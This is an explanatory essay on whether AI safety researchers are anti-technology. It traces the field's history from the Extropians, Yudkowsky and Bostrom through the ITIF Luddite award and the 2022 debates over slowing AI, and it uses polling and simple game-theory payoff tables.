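# Is the AI Safety Community Anti-Technology? The Evidence on Safety Researchers' Politics and Views of Progress

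## What "anti-technology" means here, and who counts as the AI safety community

AI safety is a field of technical and policy research that aims to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The most serious is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans in every domain and that people might be unable to control.

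Critics often accuse people in AI safety of hostility to technology, calling them "doomers" or Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The accusation became common again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Free AI* (PJ Media, 2026), the writer Alex Epstein likened the anti-AI movement to the campaign against fossil fuels, which in his view also denies huge benefits and exaggerates hazards. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, accused safety advocates of wanting to be gatekeepers of AI and of putting economic abundance at risk.

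Safety advocates usually deny being anti-technology by pointing out that many of them are long-time techno-optimists, people who believe that new technology is the main source of human improvement. Some are transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. They tend to like nuclear power and vaccines, they use today's AI heavily, and they object to building one technology that might wipe out humanity. The strongest version of the denial is that safety advocates are more pro-technology than the average person. Supporting that claim requires a survey that put the same questions to both groups, but the people who make it usually don't cite one.

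### Four different accusations

Someone who calls safety researchers anti-technology may mean that the researchers dislike technology in general, oppose one particular technology, favour rules that would slow technology as a side effect, or merely expect AI to turn out badly. Testing each of these claims requires different evidence.

Some people do dislike technology in general. Anarcho-primitivists want people to give up industry and return to small nomadic groups, as before farming. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*, an online collection of cases, lists them alongside the degrowth movement, whose members accept some technologies and reject those they think counterproductive. To learn whether safety researchers share any of this dislike, one would have to ask them about other technologies, such as nuclear power, vaccines, genetically modified crops or gene editing.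 Whether they oppose or support most of these would show whether they are anti-technology. Their opinion of AI cannot show this, because AI is the one technology they claim a special reason to oppose.

Opposition to a single technology is much more common, and it comes from many kinds of people. The same collection describes the Horse Association of America, which formed in 1919 and in the early 1920s distributed a million copies of its publications a year to hold back the tractor. That campaign is not evidence that its members disliked other technologies, such as the telephone. Scientists have also paused work in their own field. Geneticists observed a moratorium on genetic engineering in 1974, then resumed under guidelines after the Asilomar conference of 1975. A current example is Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress. In *Superintelligent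 AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, yet he calls AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. The scope of what people ask for is the relevant evidence. A bill that forbids only superintelligence suggests opposition to a single technology, whereas a demand to close every data centre would not.

The accusation about side effects is that such a line may not hold. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to another article by Miotti, grants that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but argues that the same systems could help develop the vaccine and that a ban meant to prevent the first might also preclude the second. This objection applies even to people who love vaccines, because it concerns a rule's effects rather than its supporters' motives. American nuclear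 power is a precedent. According to *Historical Examples*, complex and changing regulations drove up the cost of US reactors and made new ones very hard to build, and some of the people who favoured those rules may well have favoured reactors too. To test the accusation, one would measure costs, delays and abandoned projects after a rule takes effect, especially for products the rule was never meant to cover. The Dossier's complaint that compliance costs would shut small firms out of AI is also about side effects, so evidence about anyone's fondness for technology cannot answer it.

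That leaves the expectation of a bad outcome, which is a forecast and can be right or wrong whether or not the forecaster likes technology. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the figure "not unreasonable". Hubinger holds this view while working for a company that builds AI. Stated probabilities are the natural evidence here, but they show only what a person expects. They may even reflect a high opinion of technology. The Prospect article complains that boosters and doomers alike "proclaim the technology's awesome power".

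A person can be anti-technology in some of these four senses and not in others. A hypothetical engineer might want more nuclear power stations and speak at planning meetings in favour of new flats on her own street. She also wants governments to ban superintelligence by treaty until someone can show how to control it, because she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five if companies carry on as they are. She does not dislike technology in general, but she opposes one technology and expects a bad outcome unless policy changes. Whether she favours rules that slow other technology depends on how the treaty would work. If it rationed computer chips so tightly that drug research suffered, she would be favouring such rules, despite her support for reactors.

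Other people could easily combine these views differently. A colleague might share her one-in-five estimate, reject the treaty as unenforceable and take a job at an AI company. A neighbour might oppose the power station and the flats and think superintelligence is a marketing slogan. Of the three, only the neighbour, who would never count as a doomer, shows signs of disliking technology in general.

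### What the Luddites objected to

The original Luddites do not fit the insult well either. They were mostly skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who wrecked machines and threatened their owners between 1811 and 1817. In *Writings of the Luddites*, Binfield (2004) rejects the idea that they feared all technology. In his account, owners used machines, often run by less-skilled workers, to lower wages and make inferior goods that damaged the trade's reputation. Nottinghamshire stocking-makers, for instance, objected to wide frames that produced cheap material to be cut and sewn, whereas a proper stocking came off the frame in one piece.

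In a declaration of 1 January 1812, reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the framework knitters said they would destroy frames that made certain "spurious articles" and frames whose workers were not paid the agreed prices or were not paid in coin. This implies that they would spare a frame that made honest goods at the agreed rate. The attacks were less selective in practice. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a reward notice for men who broke five frames at Lenton, near Nottingham, and the notice says all five were working at the full price.

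Workers' aims also differed by region. In Yorkshire, croppers, who sheared woollen cloth by hand, wanted the new machinery gone, which comes close to opposing one technology. Nottinghamshire workers protested chiefly against wage cuts. The knitters there used frames every day and objected to particular uses of them, a narrower objection still. Binfield also notes that the unrest subsided, with the help of spies and soldiers, after the government lifted wartime trade restrictions, food prices eased and some employers made concessions. He takes this as evidence that machinery was not the main cause.

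People now use "Luddite" much more loosely. NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* reports that the investor David Friedberg, an adviser to the White House, dismissed the forecast that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea." Some campaigners and students have proudly adopted the name, so a self-described Luddite in 2026 may be someone who wants technology to be used in ways that are fair to workers, or someone who has given up a smartphone.

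### Whose views are in question

A safety researcher works to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through technical or policy research. The AI safety community includes these researchers and the funders, organisers and writers around them. Several other groups overlap with the community, but none contains all of it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It first focused on global poverty and has become a large source of staff and money for AI safety, though many of its members still work on malaria or farm animal welfare. The rationalist community is made up of the readers and writers of two websites, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Outsiders find these groups hard to tell apart. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions,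 separates effective altruists, who mostly provide funding, from "safetyists", who do research and campaign. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although he is a researcher and campaigner who founded LessWrong.

The staff of AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are another group. Some are safety researchers, but many more build or sell products. Some of the staff are open to restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,000 laboratory employees endorsed developing the means to "pace" the most advanced AI, according to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026).

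Another group campaigns for a pause, a temporary or conditional halt to developing the most capable systems. Its street protests are small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The political coalition that now wants AI slowed is far broader and includes many people with no background in the field. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and five Nobel laureates among the signatories.

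Findings about one of these populations are weak evidence about another. Suppose a survey of 1,000 effective altruists found that 80% supported some technology, and that 150 of the respondents were safety researchers. The 200 who did not support it could include all 150 researchers or none of them, so support among the researchers could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Narrowing that range would require separate results for the researchers.

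People also often join a group because they already hold the opinion that a survey then measures. Few people would take a job in AI safety if they thought AI was harmless, or march for a pause they opposed. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, according to The Next Web (2026). Safety researchers would not necessarily give the same answers as those experts, since they may have similar knowledge but have entered the field because of AI's dangers. Critics confuse these groups when they treat a protester's placard as the opinion of researchers, as do defenders who cite a transhumanist philosopher to defend a coalition that includes Bannon.

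### The neighbouring camps

Accelerationists, who often use the label e/acc (short for "effective accelerationism"), want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. They expect AI to advance medicine and raise living standards. Texas Public Radio distinguishes them from the "tech right", which also dislikes regulation but has the nationalist aim of American dominance over China.

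The progress movement is a loose group of writers and institutes that study and promote technological and economic progress. It took shape after 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for a new discipline of "progress studies". Its members want to know why some eras and places invent and build more than others, and which laws or habits get in the way.

YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard") want more homes built, chiefly by loosening planning rules. Their name is a response to NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), who oppose local building. The abundance movement extends the idea to energy and infrastructure and draws on both American parties. Support for either cause is a useful test of whether someone dislikes technology and growth in general, since a person who did would be unlikely to campaign for power lines.

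Libertarians put individual liberty first and distrust state power. On technology, many of them favor what the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation", which means that people may try new things by default and regulators must justify stepping in. A safety advocate who wants a licensing law will clash with them over what governments should do, even if they agree about technology itself.

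### The public as a yardstick

Testing the claim that safety advocates like technology more than the average person does requires a baseline for public opinion. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) provides one for AI. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2021 the figures were 37%, 18% and 45%. Age makes only a modest difference. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 47% among people aged 50 to 64 to 59% among those 65 and over, so the baseline would be much the same for a younger comparison group.

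The result does not depend on Pew's wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected respondents and finds more negative than positive views in every one. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Worry about extinction is therefore no longer limited to safety researchers, although concern is weaker than a forecast and the poll did not ask for probabilities.

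By this measure, a group could be more enthusiastic than the public without being very enthusiastic. But the Pew question covers AI in daily life, and a researcher who uses a chatbot all day and dreads superintelligence could honestly give any of the three answers. The question also doesn't measure attitudes to technology in general, which the public seems to distinguish from attitudes to AI. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while about half said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must hold both views.

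## Before 2015: a field started by people who wanted advanced AI

In the 1990s the people who took superintelligence seriously were mostly transhumanists, and many of them argued about it on the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians combined libertarian politics with hopes of ending ageing, settling space and copying minds from brains to computers ("uploading"). They often discussed the Singularity, a term that the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularised for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the unpredictable change that would follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also asked whether anyone could guide events so that humanity survived.

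Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, joined the list as a teenager. In *Sites*, a November 1996 post, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page offering an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two years later he was less sure that he would enjoy the result. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that superintelligent beings might take people apart for spare atoms simply because it was efficient, but he still wanted to go ahead. He reasoned that humanity would die out eventually and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. The post is strong evidence for the view that the field began with too much love of technology, though Yudkowsky was 18 when he wrote it and later repudiated its position.

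Yudkowsky had an argument for this, which he later reconstructed in order to criticise it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect which action is best. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since they have never agreed on what it is, they need a superintelligence to find out. Someone who objects that the machine would kill everyone must believe either that killing everyone is right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right, building the machine isn't wrong. The argument assumes that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it, which would be false if a machine could reason superbly in pursuit of a worthless goal.

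### A plan to build it by 2010

Yudkowsky's first serious fear was about nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that in 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts claim it would be easy to defend against hostile nanomachines with unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. During that debate he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. He kept his plan to build AI quickly, but his reason was now that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did.

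*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using its improved intelligence each time, until it surpassed people. Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005. The project needed a non-profit to fund it, and in July 2000 he and his supporters created the Singularity Institute, which planned to have a private research team design the seed AI.

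In the plan, Yudkowsky was hostile to regulation. He wanted no interference from politicians and hoped that "citadels of technophobia" would be busy with something else. He told supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI development, and to evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. He thought certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. A present-day accelerationist would object to little of this, except perhaps the motive, since Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he feared extinction.

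### What changed his mind

The Institute soon took up the question of how to make an AI benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out design features meant to make it so. Yudkowsky still treated benevolence as a problem to solve on the way to the Singularity, and the prospect of failure did not yet make him want to stop.

That came in late 2002. By his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone, including him. He had come to think that safe designs are a small fraction of the very large number of possible AI designs, so a builder who does not know how to find one will almost certainly build something unsafe. Until then he had told people who urged caution that less careful rivals would overtake anyone who slowed down. Now he saw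 that even the best available project could fail, because nothing guarantees that it is good enough. He resolved not to write the code until he knew how to do it safely.

Yudkowsky writes that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" at that moment, but he seems to have stayed in favour of other technologies. In *Raised in Technophilia*, published the same month, he describes growing up on the writer Jerry Pournelle's defence of technology against people who feared famine and nuclear power, and says he still doesn't think his childhood self was far wrong about who the "Bad Guys" were. He complains that American regulators approve drugs too slowly, repeating an estimate that the longer process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. One reader replied under the essay that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because a regulator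 exists. Whoever is right about drugs, Yudkowsky wanted less regulation of medicine after six years of worrying about AI.

The evidence for the early enthusiasm is stronger than the evidence for the change of heart. The posts from 1996 to 2000 survive with their dates. The account of 2002 is Yudkowsky's own, written six years later, and he warns in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he does not fully trust his memory of his old arguments. But the Institute's stated purpose moved in the same direction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that the original plan had tried to bring about. The Institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

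### Bill Joy and the order of inventions

Some technologists wanted to stop much earlier. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could misuse them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He proposed that people give up some lines of research altogether, which he called relinquishment. Joy had spent his career building computer systems, so the label "Luddite" fits him poorly too.

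The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, shared much of Joy's alarm. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thanked Joy for discussions and wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. But he disagreed with Joy about the remedy. He argued that if a technology is feasible and profitable, someone will probably develop it, because no ban is completely effective in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere after a single escape.

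Governments and funders can, however, influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. For example, vaccines, protective gear and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defences against hostile nanomachines should be in place before many countries can make such machines. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme is one descendant of the idea.

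In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He knew it was dangerous, and had described a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device because someone asked it to solve a mathematical problem. But he argued that people would have to face that danger eventually. If superintelligence came first, it could help to develop defences against nanotechnology and shorten the period of vulnerability, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would help to create uploaded human minds, and it might matter that superintelligence came from those. Whether differential development favours speeding up AI therefore depends on which dangers someone expects AI to reduce and which they expect it to add.

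Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which the field adopted, also includes a commitment to technology. He counted becoming "posthuman", with far longer lives and greater mental powers, among the prospects that humanity could lose. A world in which people survive but never become posthuman is therefore an existential disaster under his definition, even if everyone in it is content. He gave the example of a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and permanently stops progress, though he thought this kind of disaster much less likely than extinction.

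Even so, Bostrom wanted governments to restrict and monitor the use of advanced nanotechnology temporarily if it arrived before reliable defences, and to use force as a last resort against countries that refused to take part. Libertarians would object to this more than to any of his hopes for the future.

### What a delay costs, and what it can buy

A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the loss from slow progress. Stars are burning now, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people living good lives. For each century of delay, the people that energy could have supported never live.

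Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. Advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so the stars could support 10³⁸ minds at any one time. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which he rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, he repeats the calculation with 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star and gets a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

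This looks like an overwhelming case for speed, and Bostrom says so before rejecting it. Extinction would forfeit the whole future, and a delay forfeits only a slice of it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't print the working, but it is short. Let *P* be the chance that humanity reaches the stars without any delay, and *T* the number of years for which it could then use them, each worth the same. The expected number of good years is *P* × *T*. If a delay of *D* years raises the chance by one percentage point, the expected number becomes (*P* + 0.01) × (*T* − *D*). The two are equal when

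*D* = 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*P* + 0.01)

Since *P* + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, the break-even delay is at least 1% of *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, but even if the usable future lasts only one billion, the break-even delay is at least 10 million years. If the chance of success starts at 50%, it is almost 20 million years.

On the same figures, a ten-year pause would be worth the delay if it reduced existential risk by one part in a hundred million. But it would be a terrible mistake if it raised the risk by that much, for instance by letting nanotechnology arrive before the machines that could defend against it. Yudkowsky could have accepted Bostrom's arithmetic in both 2000 and 2003, but between those years he changed his mind about whether hurrying made extinction more or less likely.

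The conclusion rests on several assumptions, the most important of which is total utilitarianism. This view holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so creating a happy person counts as a gain just as making an existing person happy does. Bostrom also assumes that future lives would be worth living, that settling the stars is possible, and that a good counts as much in a million years as it does today. He believes his argument could still hold if the future were discounted somewhat, but it would not hold under much discounting. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, if the chance of success were already at least 50%, raising it by one percentage point would justify a delay of only a year or two.

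Bostrom also considers what follows if we replace the total view with a person-affecting view, on which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. The loss from extinction would then be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He considers that a huge disaster, but one in the same range as world poverty and disease. And if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive could live to enjoy the far future, they have a strong reason to want medicine and other technology quickly, before they die of old age. *Existential Risks* gives a figure of about 150,000 deaths a day, so about 550 million people would die during a ten-year delay. A person who holds this view and expects AI to cure ageing can reasonably resist a long pause while agreeing with Bostrom about the danger.

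Later writers mostly kept the part of the argument about safety. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers typically use the phrase to mean the loss from extinction or a flawed future, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

### Libertarian friends, and what the founders can prove

The early field also had libertarian allies and donors. Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who co-founded PayPal, was one of the Singularity Institute's main donors in the 2000s, long before he attacked AI safety as a route to tyranny. The economist Robin Hanson, who had written for the Extropians' magazine in the 1990s, shared the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's complaint about slow drug approval took up a point Hanson had raised the same day. In February 2009, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and *Overcoming Bias* became Hanson's personal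 blog. In January 2015, Harper's Magazine published *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Frank, 2015), whose subtitle placed its subjects "among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley".

These ties are easy to overrate. Hanson was a prominent critic of Yudkowsky's central forecast, and MIRI later published their exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that suddenly improves itself and far surpasses everyone else. Thiel's donations show his own hopes for the Institute, and Bostrom's readiness to use force shows that a leading transhumanist could be far from libertarian. Surveys of LessWrong's readers are a better guide to their politics than the opinions of one donor.

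The founders' writings refute one version of the charge, that worry about AI grew out of a dislike of technology, but they don't show what safety researchers believe now. Even Yudkowsky's 1998 posts are a poor guide to his own views in 2003. The early members were also unusual. In 2000 hardly anyone would pay for work on superintelligence, so the people who thought about it were mostly those who already found it thrilling. Once the field had salaries and a reputation for taking catastrophe seriously, it could attract people who had never wished to upload their minds and who came because they were frightened or wanted a research job.

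## 2015 to 2022: the Luddite label, and a community reluctant to ask for a slowdown

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award and invited the public to vote for the worst. One nominee was "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. Others included the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food, and states that limited automatic number-plate readers. In January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote, and its president, Robert Atkinson, named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as contributors to the panic. ITIF did not say how many people voted, and the voters were self-selected, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion.

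ITIF described neo-Luddites as people who want a world largely free of risk and innovation. Yet Atkinson conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and called both men pioneers of science and technology. His main objection was that frightening talk would make politicians and the public less willing to support AI, which he wanted to accelerate for the sake of jobs and wages. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* quotes his warning that the campaign could "dry up funding for AI research", apart from money for controlling AI. He also considered the worry premature. Gizmodo Australia reprinted his view that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away.

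*Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity, asked whether supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were Luddites too. It also noted that ITIF's 2014 award had gone to the states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. ITIF had thus sided with Musk's company a year before it counted Musk himself among the Luddites.

The best-known reply came from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters in favour of beneficial AI and against autonomous weapons, and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of modern computing and control theory, had also warned about superhuman machines. They wrote that the movement's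 goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure it could continue. They expected research to slow down if nobody did the safety work, because an accident like the stock market's "Flash Crash" could destroy public confidence.

The early evidence went against Atkinson's prediction about funding. Russell and Tegmark replied that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate heated up, including a billion dollars for the new company OpenAI, some of it from Musk. Investment might have grown even faster without the alarm, but alarm also brought money in. Transformer reports that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the danger famous, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

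The statement about the movement's goal fairly described the 2015 letters. It stopped being true of part of the field in March 2023, when Tegmark's own institute published an open letter calling for a pause.

### Why so few people asked for a slowdown

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said the most common question he got about AI risk was why people who feared AI didn't fight the companies building it. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI was similar, because the people working on capabilities, which means making AI more powerful, belonged to the same social world as the people working on safety, and often to the same company.

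Safety advocates had helped create the leading AI laboratories. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to keep AI from doing harm. Some of its safety researchers later left to start Anthropic, which announced that it had raised $580 million. Alexander says most of that money came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed the company would be more careful.

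The safety community could lose the benefits of these ties, since the laboratories paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or mildly friendly towards safety work, and Alexander feared that a campaign against their field would make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He also hoped the companies would agree to some precautions voluntarily. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, had said it might be best to pause once superintelligence was close.

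Alexander's other main worry was about who would build superintelligence first. Public shaming would do the most harm to the companies that could be shamed, and these were the ones that listened to safety researchers. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to get there in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that the answer could change if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, because thirty more years might bring much better safety methods. The argument therefore depends on how long a delay would last, which nobody knew.

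Alexander later became less worried about regulation and China, at least where the rules are light. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critic's reply to one of his later essays, he argued that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, while the United States had roughly ten times China's computing power. But a slowdown would set the United States back far more than a 2% rise in training costs would, so this argument does little to address his 2022 worry about slowing down.

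Alexander did not reject government action altogether. He imagined a coalition with trade unions, anti-technology conservatives, civil libertarians and campaigners for fair algorithms. He also imagined rules that let only three large companies do the research, and do it slowly. He wrote that as a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated this idea but would accept it if nothing else worked. Critics who now accuse safety advocates of seeking control or making populist alliances could quote this passage, but he was listing possibilities, and he concluded that the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim".

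A liking for technology also played a part. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, collected people's reasons for avoiding the subject. Some who were grateful for technology disliked even appearing to side with Luddites. Others hoped that AI would extend their own lives, the reason for haste that Bostrom had connected with the person-affecting view. Grace also quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued against lobbying for regulation because he predicted that it would fail and would make AI researchers regard safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

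A few people thought faster AI might even be safer. Grace cited the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2015, much as Bostrom had in 2002, that advanced AI could help with other global risks. She added that she hadn't heard the argument recently.

The record of these years is too mixed to prove that safety researchers had no wish to slow technology, though defenders of the field sometimes treat it as proof. Alexander wrote that many people in AI safety already believed the best hope was to delay superintelligence until someone knew how to control it. Much of their public silence was tactical, so they might start asking for a slowdown if their tactics changed.

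### A shared hope of utopia

Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, thought Alexander had missed a deeper reason for the friendship. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he proposes that both camps want a technological utopia and see artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, as the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make an AI's goals match human values, a task called alignment. He thinks the safety researchers' vision of the future is, if anything, the more extreme of the two.

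Heninger compares AI safety researchers with three kinds of environmentalist. Degrowth environmentalists want less economic activity. Alternative-energy environmentalists want plenty of energy, but from sources such as nuclear or solar power instead of fossil fuels. Clean-fossil-fuel environmentalists accept coal and oil and try to make them less harmful, for example by removing sulphur from smoke. Heninger thinks AI safety researchers are most like the third group, which would explain why they so often take jobs at AI companies or found new ones.

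If he is right, the Luddite label was badly wrong for this period, and the opposite charge is stronger. A researcher who assumes that AGI is the way to cure disease and settle space may never ask whether people could do these things without it. Heninger wants more people to ask. He supports long-term progress but doubts that AGI is the best way to achieve it, and he refuses to treat AGI as inevitable.

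His evidence is his impression of the people around him, not a survey or a count. He and a LessWrong reader who agreed with him, and who called AGI "essentially a trap", are both counterexamples to any strict version of his claim. The reader opposes degrowth today because billions of people depend on the economy's energy, but thinks an early, deliberate limit on fossil fuels might have prevented much suffering. On this view, AI is still at that early stage, so giving it up would do relatively little harm. The argument weakens as more people come to rely on AI.

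### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

In her essay, published on 22 December 2022, Grace complained that people who were willing to design a perfectly benevolent super-AI thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She counted three things as slowing down: reducing the speed of AI research in general, moving effort from riskier to safer work, and halting some projects until their builders could show they were safe. She thought some of these measures were probably worthwhile, but her main point was that people should think about them.

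Many of Grace's opponents said that nobody can stop a valuable technology. She replied with a list of technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The list also included vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

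The list is good evidence that societies can slow valuable technologies, but much weaker evidence that they should. An ITIF supporter could use the strep A case against Grace, who says the caution was often "probably-excessive". A member of the progress movement would want to know why slowing AI would go better than slowing vaccines did, and Grace would have to answer that advanced AI is far more dangerous.

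She looked most carefully at the claim that AI is an arms race, in which a cautious country or company loses. She set out some simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the second game, any building destroys everything, which costs each player 10 units. In the third, there is a 50% chance of that destruction. One player's payoffs are as follows.

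| Who builds | Plain arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You alone | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Your rival alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In a plain arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does. If building is certain to lead to destruction, neither player has a reason to build. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

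If the chance of destruction is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which beats the zero from mutual restraint whenever *p* is below 45%. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, and at that level her third game is an ordinary arms race. But Grace acknowledges that a loss of 10 units is far too small for human extinction. If the loss is 100 units, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below about 8%.

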